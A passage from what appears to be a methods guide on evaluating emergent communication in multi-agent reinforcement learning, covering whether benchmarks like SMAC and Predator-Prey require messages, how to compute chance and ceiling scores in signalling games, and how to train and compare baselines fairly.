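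Learning when not to send a message is harder. Zuo and colleagues argue that a team reward gives an agent little reason to stop talking, because it is rarely clear from the reward which message made a difference. They first trained agents with unlimited messages, then estimated each message's value by comparing the expected reward with and without it. Finally, they trained the agents to stop sending low-value messages while otherwise behaving as before. The results show that a task can depend on messages and still need very few of them. In Hallway, the agents still won every episode with 99% of the communication removed, and in Traffic Junction about 5% of it was enough.

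However, training becomes unreliable in these tasks. Boldt and Mortensen note that planning and guessing what another agent knows are hard for reinforcement learning even without an invented language. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, two of the four rival communication methods gained nothing in Hallway, and a third, TarMAC, gained about 50 points. MASIA nearly solved Hallway but, as described below, failed in the harder versions of another game. A baseline that is strong on one task can therefore be very weak on another, where beating it is little evidence that a new architecture is good.

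Tasks with more parts also have more settings that can produce a result by accident. Boldt and Mortensen warn that an effect attributed to a task's design may really come from a setting such as the learning rate or the number of steps the program collects before each update. In a signalling game, a researcher can usually hold such settings fixed and check, but in a navigation task they also change how well the agents explore, with or without messages.

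### StarCraft maps that agents can play blind

Researchers should first check whether a task needs communication, since agents may do well without it. The best-known evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 StarCraft II battle maps on which a team of agents fights the game's built-in AI. Each agent controls one unit, sees only part of the battlefield and has no communication channel. A method's score is the share of battles its team wins.

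In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained teams with MAPPO, a widely used algorithm, giving each agent only its own identity number and the current time step. Each agent could therefore learn only a fixed sequence of actions, or fixed action probabilities for each time step. The researchers then ran QMIX on the maps that MAPPO hadn't completely solved.

On four of the maps, the blind teams trained with MAPPO did as well as teams that could see. On several others they did clearly worse but still won a substantial share of battles. Both algorithms failed on only four of the 14 maps. Blind teams can do well because the original maps always start with the same units in the same places, so a team that has found a good sequence of moves can largely repeat it.

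Ellis and colleagues also checked how much QMIX's estimates of the future reward of the team's actions depended on what the trained agents saw. When the researchers hid every feature and predicted those estimates from the time step alone, the error was 5 to 10% of the average estimate for most of an episode and about 15% at its peak.

According to SMACv2, hidden information matters to a team only when one agent sees something that is relevant to another agent's actions and that the other agent can't see or work out. This condition is also a good test of whether messages can help. The original SMAC maps mostly fail it because the units see so far that they share most of the relevant information.

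SMACv2 starts each battle with a random mix of units in random positions, and makes the units' sight and attack ranges differ more. With these changes, blind teams no longer learn to win. In an optional extension, only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it when it is in range. The others may not see it, and then have to infer from their teammate's behaviour that it is there.

Random starts force agents to use their observations but not to communicate. Zuo and colleagues found that on one SMACv2 map their agents won 55% of battles after dropping 98% of their messages, while MASIA won 49% with all of its messages. They suggest that the randomness favours methods without communication. On the original map "corridor", agents need to see but apparently don't need messages. It was one of the four maps that blind teams couldn't learn, yet MAPPO won 77% of battles there without a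 communication channel in the experiments by Zuo and colleagues.

Some researchers have instead built maps around hidden information. In 1o_2r_vs_4r, a scout and two fighters start at random points and have to defeat four enemies, which also start at random points. Only the scout knows where the enemies are. Zuo and colleagues trained agents on this map at different communication rates, and the agents' performance dropped significantly as the rate fell.

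### The 2026 audit of 37 scenarios

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) trained four agents to predict each other's next actions. Some of the agents received no input, not even the time. Agents with sight and memory scored 9.97. Blind agents still scored 8.94 or 9.23 because they had settled into predictable habits. When two of the four agents were replaced with partners that followed fixed rules, every type of agent dropped to between 4 and 5.

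Tessera and colleagues (2026) extended the question to 37 scenarios. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, MAPPO and the related but simpler IPPO, each with and without memory, using ten random seeds, and asked four questions about the trained agents.

- **Do agents benefit from memory?** Agents with memory have to score significantly higher than agents that react only to what they currently see, and their actions have to depend on the past. If memory doesn't help, the current view is usually enough.
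- **Does a teammate's private information help predict an agent's actions?** The measure is I(what agent i has seen and done ; action of agent j | what agent j has seen and done). Here I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. It is zero if agent j's own experience already accounts for everything.
- **Do agents coordinate at the same instant?** Their simultaneous actions have to be linked more closely than their current views explain.
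- **Do agents respond to each other over time?** One agent's past has to help predict another's next action.

The researchers recalculated every measure after shuffling the order of each agent's actions within an episode. They counted a value only if it exceeded the average for the shuffled data.

| Environment family | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information matters | Same-instant coordination | Coordination over time |
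|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original-style maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

SMAX is a fast imitation of SMAC. In MaBrax, each agent controls part of one robot's body, and in Overcooked the agents cook together. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and have to give each other hints.

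MPE was the only family in which every scenario passed all four tests. Private information mattered in 20% of scenarios in Overcooked V1, where every agent sees everything, and in 82% in V2, which hides some information. The designers made this change on purpose, so the increase is some evidence that the test works. For StarCraft-style maps, the share was two thirds in both versions, so the redesign may not have made private information more important.

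Hanabi depends on hints, yet it failed three of the four tests. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to MAPPO and IPPO not using memory well. All four tests describe what these algorithms learned, so a better algorithm might behave differently in the same game.

A "yes" is also weaker evidence than a "no", because three of the tests only require a value to exceed the shuffled average, and a scenario passes if any agent passes under any of the training set-ups. MPE's reference task passed every test, although its private information and influence over time were both low. The researchers attribute these low values to the wide channel, which supplies the goal again at every step, so the agents can just react. The speaker-listener task, which has a narrow channel, had the highest influence measure of the three MPE tasks, above 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

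The column on private information is the most useful for research on communication, because a message can help only if the sender knows something the receiver doesn't. But the audit didn't compare scores with and without a channel, and most of its scenarios have no explicit channel. Researchers who want to use one of these scenarios still have to run that comparison.

### Tuning a task until messages matter

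In Predator-Prey, agents hunt together on a grid. Pina and colleagues used four agents and two moving prey on a 7 × 7 grid. Catching a prey takes at least two agents and earns the team a reward of 20. Each step reduces the reward by 0.04. If an agent tries to catch a prey alone, the team's reward changes by 4p, with p set to −0.50, −0.75 or −1.0, so the team loses 2, 3 or 4.

At −0.50, communication didn't seem critical. At −0.75 and −1.0, agents trained without messages couldn't solve the task, but agents using MARC, the paper's own method, or the older CommNet could. TarMAC and MASIA earned positive rewards only at −0.50.

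A simple calculation suggests why the penalty matters so much. Suppose an agent stands next to a prey and a teammate will join the attack with probability q. Ignoring later steps, attacking is worth 20q − 4|p|(1 − q) on average, which is better than doing nothing only if

q > 4|p| / (20 + 4|p|)

The threshold is 9% for p = −0.50, 13% for −0.75 and 17% for −1.0. Early in training, agents attack more or less at random and rarely together. If q is below the threshold, they learn that attacking is a bad idea and may stop before they discover that joint attacks are rewarded. A message that announces an attack can raise q well above the threshold.

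With the penalty, agents lose more reward for mistakes but see the same things as before, and silent agents fail to learn. As in Hallway, this failure is evidence about the algorithms as much as about the game, since a silent strategy, such as hunting in pairs, may still exist. Two of the four communication methods also failed, so having a channel was not enough. A task in which messages are indispensable in principle has to hide information, as the map with the scout does.

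Still, the procedure is worth copying. Researchers vary the penalty for poor coordination, train agents with and without a channel at several values, and look for the range in which only the agents with a channel succeed. They should report the whole range and fix the value before comparing architectures. A comparison only at −0.75 would make TarMAC and MASIA look unable to play Predator-Prey, and one only at −0.50 would make messages look almost unnecessary.

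## Working out the lowest and highest possible scores

For a signalling game, a researcher can calculate the chance level and the ceiling before training any agents. Tasks in which agents also move or fight are too complicated for this calculation, so researchers have to train extra teams to find the two scores.

### Chance

In a discrimination game, chance accuracy is 1 divided by the number of candidates, including the target, regardless of how many objects the world contains. With five distractors it is 1/6, or 17%. With 255 distractors, as in the natural-image game of Yao and colleagues, it is 0.4%.

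A reconstruction game has no list of candidates, so the chance score depends on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose each object has eight attributes with eight values each. That makes 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, objects, and a receiver that guesses at random gets the whole object right 0.000006% of the time. If the score counts each attribute separately, the same receiver averages 12.5%.

*XferBench* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) reports both measures for a pair trained on this game. The pair got 0.014% of whole objects right, more than 2,000 times chance, and 24% of attributes, just under twice chance. A pair whose sender always conveyed one attribute correctly, and whose receiver guessed the other seven, would get 23% of attributes right but only 0.00005% of whole objects. Two pairs can therefore score about the same on attributes and differ almost 300-fold on whole objects.

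These figures assume that all answers are equally common. If they aren't, a researcher can calculate the true chance level per attribute by finding the share of the test set that has each attribute's most common value, then averaging those shares.

### The ceiling for a given number of messages

The ceiling depends on how many different messages the sender uses, and a short argument gives the exact relation. Take one round with d candidates, including the target, and write down the message that the sender would use for each. Suppose m of the candidates share a message. The target is one of those m with probability m/d. The receiver can't tell them apart, so it then picks the right one with probability 1/m. Multiplying the two gives 1/d, whatever m is. Each different message among the candidates adds 1/d to the success rate, so on average

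success rate = (number of different messages among the candidates) / d

The rule applies only when the receiver makes the best use of every message and each candidate is equally likely to be the target.

Now suppose the program draws the candidates independently and uniformly, and the sender's k messages split the objects into equal groups. A particular message is missing from the candidates with probability (1 − 1/k)ᵈ. The expected number of different messages is therefore k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵈ), and

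ceiling = k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵈ) / d

This is the formula used earlier for partial descriptions, with p = 1/k. No uneven split can give a higher score, because moving objects from a common message to a rare one raises the rare message's chance of appearing among the candidates by more than it lowers the common message's chance.

XferBench's small discrimination game, for example, has 256 objects (four attributes with four values each) and five distractors, so d is 6.

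| What the sender names | Messages | Ceiling, candidates drawn independently | Ceiling, all six candidates different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| One attribute | 4 | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| Two attributes | 16 | 85.6% | 86.3% |
| Three attributes | 64 | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| All four attributes | 256 | 99.0% | 100% |

A sender that never mentions the fourth attribute reaches 96%. The networks that Boldt and Mortensen trained on this game scored above 95%, so their high score is no evidence that their messages describe whole objects.

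The size of the objects hardly affects the ceiling. Boldt and Mortensen also trained agents on objects with 12 attributes of eight values each, which makes 69 billion possible objects, and again used five distractors. A sender that gives the values of just two attributes has 64 possible messages, so its ceiling is also 96%.

In a reconstruction game scored on whole objects, the receiver in effect chooses from a list that contains every object once, so by the same counting rule the ceiling is the number of messages divided by the number of objects. The sender that names three of the four attributes would score 64/256, or 25%. If the game scored attributes separately, the same sender would score 81%, since the receiver would know three attributes and guess the fourth. The same code can score 96%, 81% or 25%, depending on the game.

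The formula can also be used to estimate the minimum number of messages a pair must be using from its success rate. When there are many more messages than candidates, the ceiling is close to 1 − n/(2k), where n is the number of distractors. A pair that fails in 5% of rounds against five distractors must use at least about 5 / (2 × 0.05) = 50 different messages. A 90% success rate against 255 distractors takes about 1,200, so it is a far more impressive result than 95% against five.

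### Checking the calculation against EGG

The number of messages in the formula can't exceed what the channel allows. XferBench's small game has six symbols, one of which ends the message, and a maximum length of ten. That allows about 12 million messages, far more than the 256 objects, so the channel imposes no limit here.

In EGG's *Objects game*, a ready-made discrimination game, the default settings limit accuracy to 86%. The objects have five attributes with four values each, and there are three distractors, so chance is 25%. The vocabulary is ten symbols and the message length is one, so the sender has only ten messages for 1,024 objects. Agents that score 80% are therefore 90% of the way from chance to the best possible score, though someone who doesn't know about the limit may blame them for the whole gap to 100%.

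The sample command on the same page raises the vocabulary to 1,100 symbols, enough to give each object its own message, but it also reduces the number of distractors to one. Chance accuracy is then 50%, and a sender that names only one of the five attributes can reach 87.5%.

The highest possible score also depends on whether the candidates in a round can repeat. If a distractor can be identical to the target, even a perfect code sometimes fails, which is why the independent column of the table stops at 99.0%. EGG's documentation describes each round in a data set as a "unique combination" of a target and distractors, so no round occurs twice, but a single round could still contain the same object twice. The EGG game that Boldt and Mortensen ran reads its objects from text files, so whether candidates repeat in that game depends on what the files contain.

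Anyone can check this by counting the test rounds in which a distractor equals the target. In the 256-object game, the effect is at most one percentage point. With EGG's default test set of 1,000 rounds and a success rate of 96%, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so the test could easily miss the difference.

### Harder distractors

Chance stays the same when distractors become more similar to the target, but the ceiling for an incomplete description can fall sharply. For example, suppose a sender names shape, colour and size but never position, and the five distractors are all different and share the target's shape and colour. Only 16 objects have that shape and colour, one for each combination of four sizes and four positions, and the messages can separate them only by size. Six of these objects have 3.5 different sizes on average, so the ceiling is 59%, compared with 97% for random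 distractors.

A sender that names only shape and colour drops to chance accuracy, as in the earlier example with three distractors, while one that names all four attributes still scores 100%. Such a game separates good descriptions from mediocre ones far better than the original.

Repeats also become a serious problem. If the program draws the five distractors independently from the 16 similar objects, the target is among them in 28% of rounds, and no code can exceed 86% accuracy. A researcher who overlooked this might conclude that the agents had failed to learn the fine distinctions.

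For images, EGG has a setting, off by default, that draws distractors from the target's own concept, such as other cats when the target is a cat. With photographs, nobody can list every object, so a researcher can't calculate the ceiling from the attributes. The counting rule still applies to a trained sender. The researcher runs the sender on every candidate in the test rounds, counts the different messages in each round and divides by the number of candidates. This gives the score that an ideal receiver would get with this sender. If the actual score is much lower, the receiver isn't using all the information in the messages.

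### Where the simplest learners end up

Learners may stay below the highest possible score, like the pair that used one symbol for both the cup and the key. Signalling theory, the branch of game theory that grew out of Lewis's work, has exact results about where very simple learners end up. In its standard game, the receiver chooses among all the objects, so the chance score is 1 divided by the number of objects.

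With three objects and three symbols, there are three main kinds of outcome:

- In a signalling system, every object has its own symbol, and the pair always succeeds.
- In a pooling equilibrium, the sender's choice of symbol has nothing to do with the object, and the pair succeeds a third of the time.
- In partial pooling, the sender uses symbol 1 for both the first and the second object, and switches between symbols 2 and 3 for the third. The receiver picks the third object whenever it gets 2 or 3, and guesses between the other two when it gets 1. The third object always succeeds and the others succeed half the time, so the score is (1 + ½ + ½)/3, or two thirds.

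Two thirds is also the highest possible score for a game with three objects and only two symbols. A score of 67% can therefore mean either that the pair did as well as possible or that it wasted a symbol, and readers can't tell which without knowing how many symbols were available.

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, studied learners that need only a memory of past successes. The sender has an urn for each object, which starts with a ball for each symbol. To send a message, it draws a ball at random from the urn for the object it sees. The receiver has an urn for each symbol, which starts with a ball for each object, and it chooses an object by drawing from the urn for the symbol it receives. Both then put back the ball they drew, and only after a success do they add another of the same kind.

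Take two objects, 1 and 2, and two symbols, A and B. At first the sender and receiver choose at random and succeed half the time. Suppose the first round is a success with object 2 and symbol A. The sender now chooses A for object 2 with probability 2/3, and the receiver answers A with object 2 with the same probability. The success rate for object 2 rises to 61%, while that for object 1 drops to 42%, because the receiver now usually takes A to mean object 2. On average the pair succeeds 51.4% of the time, a gain of only 1.4 points.

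Argiento and colleagues proved that if both objects are equally common, the success rate tends to 100% with probability 1. The pair is equally likely to end up with either of the two perfect codes.

The proof follows the rewarded rounds. Let x(1A) be the share of the sender's balls that stand for symbol A in the urn of object 1, and define x(1B), x(2A) and x(2B) in the same way. The key quantity is

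Q = x(1A) × x(2B) − x(1B) × x(2A)

Q is zero when the symbols carry no information about the objects. The chance of success in the next round is 1/2 + Q²/(2D), where D is the product of the shares of the two objects and the two symbols, so it is never below one half. The states with Q = 0 are unstable balance points, because any lucky streak moves the pair away from them and the learning rule then tends to push Q further from zero. Argiento and colleagues showed that the pair leaves all of these states for good and can settle only on one of the two perfect codes.

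With three objects and three symbols, their simulations sometimes ended in partial pooling. But such learners converge very slowly, so the runs might eventually have reached a perfect code. Argiento and colleagues left this as an open problem. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, solved it for any number of objects and symbols, again assuming that all objects are equally common. They proved that learners can settle permanently into partial pooling with a probability greater than zero.

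Hu and colleagues' result also gives the possible scores. If a line joins each object to every symbol that the learners keep using for it, the objects and symbols fall into groups. In the end states that Hu and colleagues allow, each group has a single object or a single symbol. Rounds in a group with one object always succeed. When several objects share one symbol, the receiver can get only one object's worth of rounds right. Every group therefore contributes one object's worth of success, and the score is the number of groups divided by the number of objects.

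For example, with five objects and five symbols, one symbol may cover two objects while another object has two symbols, and the remaining two objects each have their own symbol. The lines then form four groups, and the score is 80%.

The same count gives the worst end state. With at least three objects and as many symbols, one symbol can cover all the objects but one, and the last object can take up all the remaining symbols. That leaves only two groups, so the score is twice chance, which is 50% with four objects and 25% with eight. Hu and colleagues didn't calculate how often learners end up in each state, so a researcher can't use the theorem to judge how surprising a bad run is. That requires simulating many runs of the urn scheme at the required size, which takes little code.

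Even in the two-object game, learning can fail when one object is more common than the other. In the simulations by Argiento and colleagues, the receiver sometimes learned to ignore the symbols and always pick the more common object.

These learners keep a separate urn for each object or symbol, so what the sender learns about the key never affects what it does with the lamp, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for every object. The theorems therefore don't predict how often networks get stuck, but they help interpret the score at which training stalls. In a game where the receiver chooses among all five objects, a sender and receiver that stay at 80% are probably using one symbol for two of the objects.

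### Floors and ceilings for agents that act

When agents act over many steps, researchers can get both reference scores by training two additional teams. Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *HiComm*, did this for their new communication method. The agents in the floor team see only their own observations, and their message slots stay empty. The agents in the ceiling team receive every teammate's full observation at every step. A team that communicates should land somewhere in between, and its result becomes easy to read as

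share of the gap closed = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The formula also works when lower scores are better, as with the step counts that Unger and Bruni reported, because both differences then change sign.

One of the tasks is CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated attack on a computer network that has nine parts. Six attackers face five defenders for 500 steps. Zhao and colleagues trained the attackers and kept the defenders fixed. Each attacker works in one part of the network and knows only what it has found out about the machines there. With HiComm, an attacker chooses a teammate and a part of the network to ask about, and the teammate sends back one entry from its own observations. The researchers compared this with two older methods, CACOM and T2MAC, using both IPPO and MAPPO for training. The shares in this table follow from their rewards:

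| Team | Reward, IPPO | Share of gap, IPPO | Reward, MAPPO | Share of gap, MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor: no messages | 1,436 | 0% | 990 | 0% |
| CACOM | 1,517 | 25% | 1,692 | 63% |
| T2MAC | 1,623 | 57% | 1,554 | 50% |
| HiComm | 1,527 | 28% | 1,941 | 85% |
| Ceiling: all teammates' observations | 1,763 | 100% | 2,110 | 100% |

Dividing each reward by the ceiling alone would hide most of this. Silent agents already earn 81% of the ceiling reward with IPPO, so HiComm's 87% is a small gain, and T2MAC's gain is twice as large. Without the silent-agent score, HiComm's 87% with IPPO would look similar to its 92% with MAPPO.

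The floor also needs checking. Silent agents did much worse with MAPPO than with IPPO, so part of MAPPO's large gap reflects how badly it trained silent agents. A stricter comparison measures from the best silent team (1,436) to the best fully informed team (2,110). On that scale, HiComm with MAPPO closes 75% of the gap, CACOM 38% and T2MAC 18%. A weaker floor makes methods look better. Zhao and colleagues also ran a scripted attacker, which earned 181. Measured from there, even the silent IPPO team would appear to close 65% of the gap.

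The shares are unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close together. In a football task with three attackers, the IPPO floor is 0.70, the ceiling is 0.79 and HiComm scores 0.76, a share of 67%. Rounding to two decimals alone could put the true share anywhere between 56% and 78%. On the SMACv2 battles, the rewards in the paper's table imply shares of 62% to 73% for HiComm, a slightly wider range than the 69% to 72% in its text. Researchers should publish the floor and ceiling along with the share, and preferably the spread over several training runs.

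The ceiling is also less strict than the one in a signalling game, because the fully informed team still has to learn how to use a much longer input. A communicating team could in principle outscore it and get a share above 100%. Each agent in the fully informed team receives about 8,400 kilobytes per episode, compared with 7.7 for HiComm with MAPPO.

The share of the gap that a method closes can differ from one measure to another. Zhao and colleagues also counted how often the attackers completed the last stage of an attack, disrupting a service on a machine they fully control. Over 100 test episodes with MAPPO, the silent team did this 232 times, the fully informed team 497 times and the HiComm team 246 times. HiComm thus closed 85% of the gap in reward but only 5% of the gap in completed attacks. The reward also counts lesser disruption, such as compromising a machine that someone is using,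 and the messages evidently helped much more with that than with completing attacks.

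## Training the baseline and comparing other architectures with it

A baseline system's score lies between chance and the ceiling. Small differences in set-up can change that score substantially, so it is usually safer to train the baseline than to copy its score from a paper.

### Fixing the task and the data

A comparison starts with a written description of the game that fills in every entry on ReferentialGym's list and defines success. The researcher then splits the data into a training set for the agents to learn from, a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate and deciding when to stop training, and a test set for the final score. The test set should be used only once, because the best test score from twenty learning rates is partly luck. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* used 80% of the data for training and 10% for each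 of the other two sets.

The same objects can appear in both training and test rounds, even when the rounds themselves are different. Boldt and Mortensen trained their small discrimination game on 32,768 examples. With only 256 possible objects, each object is the target about 128 times, so new rounds contain only objects the agents have already seen. Their large discrimination game has 69 billion possible objects and 3.5 million examples, so nearly every object in a new round is unfamiliar. Test accuracy can therefore reflect memory in one game and generalization in another. Deliberately withholding certain objects from training is a separate test with its own measures.

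The task should also leave room for improvement. If the baseline already scores above 95%, a better design can gain only a few points, and variation between runs may hide that gain. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation* trained agents with 32 candidates and tested them with 100 to make differences between methods easier to see.

### Training the plain system

Boldt and Mortensen list a full set of EGG settings for three games. In each game, the sender and receiver are GRUs (gated recurrent units, a common type of recurrent network). The sender's internal state has 256 numbers and the receiver's has 512. Each symbol is represented by 32 numbers. The agents train with Gumbel-softmax on batches of 1,024 rounds, with a learning rate of 0.001. The other settings differ between the games. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it and the batch size.

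| Setting | Small discrimination | Large discrimination | Large reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes and values | 4 × 4 | 12 × 8 | 8 × 8 |
| Distractors | 5 | 5 | none |
| Vocabulary | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| Maximum message length | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Examples | 32,768 | 3.5 million | 1 million |
| Passes through the data | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Updates to the weights | 320 | about 342,000 | about 9,800 |

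Researchers who copy these settings can check their accuracy against Boldt and Mortensen's. Boldt and Mortensen also re-ran Mu and Goodman's concept game with artificial shapes (ShapeWorld) and bird photographs (CUB), and got accuracies comparable to the originals.

| Game | Accuracy | Chance | Share of the way from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small discrimination | above 95% | 17% | above 94% |
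| Large discrimination | above 95% | 17% | above 94% |
| Large reconstruction, whole objects | 0.014% | 0.000006% | 0.014% |
| Large reconstruction, per attribute | 24% | 13% | 13% |
| Concept game, ShapeWorld | 71% | 50% | 42% |
| Concept game, CUB | 66% | 50% | 32% |

These figures are useful for finding mistakes. If a copy of the small discrimination game stays at 60%, something is wrong with the set-up. They are less useful as scores to beat, because Boldt and Mortensen give a single figure per game, with no spread over repeated runs. For the two discrimination games they give only a lower bound, so a new design that reaches 97% may be no better than the baseline.

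The reconstruction score is an especially weak target. Boldt and Mortensen note that the game is considerably harder and that training didn't converge, but the agents also received about 35 times fewer updates than those in the large discrimination game. Another architecture that gets 35% of attributes right might score higher only because it trained longer. Anyone comparing architectures on this game should first train the baseline until its validation score stops rising.

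The original paper on Yao and colleagues' natural-image game doesn't report the accuracy of the agents that produced the published corpus. Boldt and Mortensen infer from similar experiments in that paper that their accuracy was above 90%, against a chance level of 0.4%.

### Several seeds, and the runs that fail

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines the agents' initial weights and the order of the rounds, so two runs with the same settings but different seeds can produce different results, as happened with the message counts in the plain EGG corpora.

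If two designs each have n runs, and the standard deviations of their scores are s₁ and s₂, then the difference between their average scores has a standard error of

√((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

A gap of less than about two standard deviations is weak evidence that two designs differ. With only three runs per design, even a larger gap deserves some caution, because so few runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

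Averages are also misleading when some runs fail. Suppose nine runs of the baseline reach 95% and one stays at the chance level of 17%. The average is 87%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Another architecture that scores 90% in every run has a higher average, although the baseline beats it in nine of its ten runs. Which one is preferable depends on whether the user can discard a bad run and start again. Researchers should publish every run's score along with the median and the number of failures. They should also define failure before they look at the results, for example as a score no better than that of the no-channel baseline.

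Three seeds are often too few to show that some runs fail. If one run in five fails, the chance of seeing no failure is 51% with three runs and 11% with ten.

### The same tuning effort for every design

Researchers tend to tune new designs more than old ones. If someone spends a month adjusting a new architecture and runs the baseline once on its default settings, the comparison reflects the difference in tuning. Each design should get the same number of trial runs, and researchers should search shared settings over the same range.

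*Towards Test-Time Adaptation* is a reasonable example to follow. It compares its own method with Gumbel-softmax and REINFORCE, using the same overall architecture, the same number of parameters and 100 passes through the data for all three. It tunes each method's learning rate by searching the same range, 0.00001 to 0.001. It also tunes the starting temperature of Gumbel-softmax, a setting the other two methods don't have.

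Sometimes a fair comparison requires different values for the same setting. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained populations of 100 agents to play a discrimination game with pictures of faces. They compared agents that updated their weights after every round with agents that updated after batches of 10, 100 or 500 rounds. Because the best learning rate may depend on the batch size, they tuned it separately for each. Success fell as the batches grew. But agents with larger batches both update less often and stay with the same partner for longer, so the researchers added a control in which partners stayed together for as many rounds but still updated after each one. Success also fell with longer pairings in the control, but it was higher than in the batched version at 10 and 100 rounds,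 which suggests that both effects matter.

The networks being compared also need to be similar in size, because a new architecture with twice the parameters may perform better because of its size. According to Bailey and colleagues, Resnick and others looked in a 2020 study for an upper limit on network size, beyond which agents would memorize the objects and have no reason to develop a structured code. They found evidence only for a lower limit, and larger networks seemed to help.

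### Recurrent networks, attention and Transformers

In Bailey and colleagues' survey, almost all the agents that send or read strings of symbols are recurrent networks. The survey describes Transformers as underexplored in this field, so a researcher who builds a Transformer sender will find few published scores to compare it with.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which networks learned a made-up language rather than inventing their own. Perkins (2021) found that Transformers could learn such a language but that recurrent networks learned it more efficiently, with GRUs ahead of LSTMs. Hupkes and others (2020) had found that Transformers generalized better than LSTMs on similar tasks. Bailey and colleagues leave the disagreement open. An architecture that is good at learning a language may also not be good at inventing one.

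Attention lets a network give different weight to different parts of its input. It is the central component of Transformers, but researchers can add it to other networks. Bailey and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Ri and others in which agents trained with REINFORCE played a discrimination game with images, and the sender and receiver could each attend to different areas of the picture. With attention, the agents were significantly more accurate on new objects, and the distances between their messages matched the distances between objects more closely. The survey reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so a newcomer can't use it to estimate what score to expect.

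Agents with better codes don't always succeed more often. Garcia and others (2022), also covered by the survey, gave the sender and receiver different architectures. The resulting languages were more compositional, but the agents found it harder to establish a working language. Counting only successful runs would hide this difficulty.

Toquebiau and colleagues compare two agent designs and report full numbers. Their agents send one symbol to identify one item in a scene. In the complete design, the sender scores each symbol by how much better it fits the target than the other items. In the simplified design, the sender considers only the symbol's fit to the target. The researchers trained ten populations of ten agents with each design on four data sets.

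| Data set | Candidates | Chance | Complete design | Simplified design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorReference (colours) | 3 | 33% | 99.1 ± 0.2% | 85.5 ± 0.8% |
| ManyNames (objects in photographs) | 2 | 50% | 99.6 ± 0.1% | 82.2 ± 11.7% |
| CelebA (faces) | 10 | 10% | 97.4 ± 0.7% | 38.1 ± 25.1% |
| MSCOCO (everyday scenes) | 10 | 10% | 96.5 ± 0.5% | 9.7 ± 0.2% |

The standard deviations are as informative as the averages. On MSCOCO, the simplified design stayed at chance in essentially every run. On CelebA, its runs differed so much that the average of 38% describes none of them well. With two or three candidates, the simplified design looks mediocre, and testing it only on ColorReference would not have shown that it can fail completely.

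### REINFORCE against Gumbel-softmax

*Towards Test-Time Adaptation* compares methods on four image collections, with three seeds per method. The agents had a vocabulary of ten symbols and trained with messages of up to four symbols, which allows about 10,000 messages. At test time the receiver chose from 100 candidates, so chance is 1%. For each collection, the paper also reports a harder test that the agents were not trained on, in which either the images contain two objects instead of one or the distractors closely resemble the target.

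| Test | Gumbel-softmax | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one per image | 80.2 ± 0.7% | 86.9 ± 2.3% |
| Artificial shapes, one per image | 84.2 ± 0.8% | 86.5 ± 0.2% |
| ImageNet photographs, random distractors | 73.5 ± 0.9% | 85.8 ± 1.2% |
| COCO photographs, random distractors | 86.0 ± 0.5% | 88.8 ± 0.4% |
| Handwritten digits, two per image | 23.7 ± 3.3% | 25.7 ± 5.0% |
| Artificial shapes, two per image | 38.8 ± 0.7% | 45.5 ± 2.9% |
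| ImageNet photographs, distractors of the same class | 35.4 ± 1.4% | 30.9 ± 1.3% |
| COCO photographs, similar distractors | 40.9 ± 0.4% | 42.9 ± 1.3% |

REINFORCE did better on all four standard tests, by between 2 and 12 points. Among the harder tests, Gumbel-softmax led on ImageNet by 4.5 points, about four standard errors. The two-point gap on pairs of digits is smaller than its standard error of 3.5 points, so it doesn't show which method is better.

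REINFORCE's lead on the standard tests nearly reverses what Havrylov and Titov found in 2017. Channel size may explain much of the difference, because their channel was vastly larger and REINFORCE has to discover by trial which messages work. This also fits the one exception to their result, messages of a single symbol. But the two experiments also used different images, networks and rewards, so this explanation is a guess. The practical answer is to train the baseline both ways, which EGG makes easy, and report the better result.

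A small addition to the training procedure can matter more than the choice between the two methods. Bailey and colleagues report that in the population experiments of Chaabouni and others, with more than 1,000 distractors, agents trained by reinforcement learning reached only 76% accuracy on new images, but more than 98% with Kullback-Leibler regularization. This technique penalizes the sender when an update moves its message probabilities too far from their previous values. The receiver then has a steadier code to learn from, whereas in ordinary training each agent adapts to a partner that keeps changing. A new architecture trained with such a stabilizer should be compared with a baseline that also uses it, or a gain like this one may be wrongly attributed to the architecture.

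### Regularizing and resetting receivers

The receiver can also cause errors. Bailey and colleagues summarize a 2022 analysis by Rita, Tallec and others that splits the agents' error into information loss, which occurs when the sender's messages don't identify the object, and co-adaptation loss, which occurs when the receiver misreads what the messages do convey.

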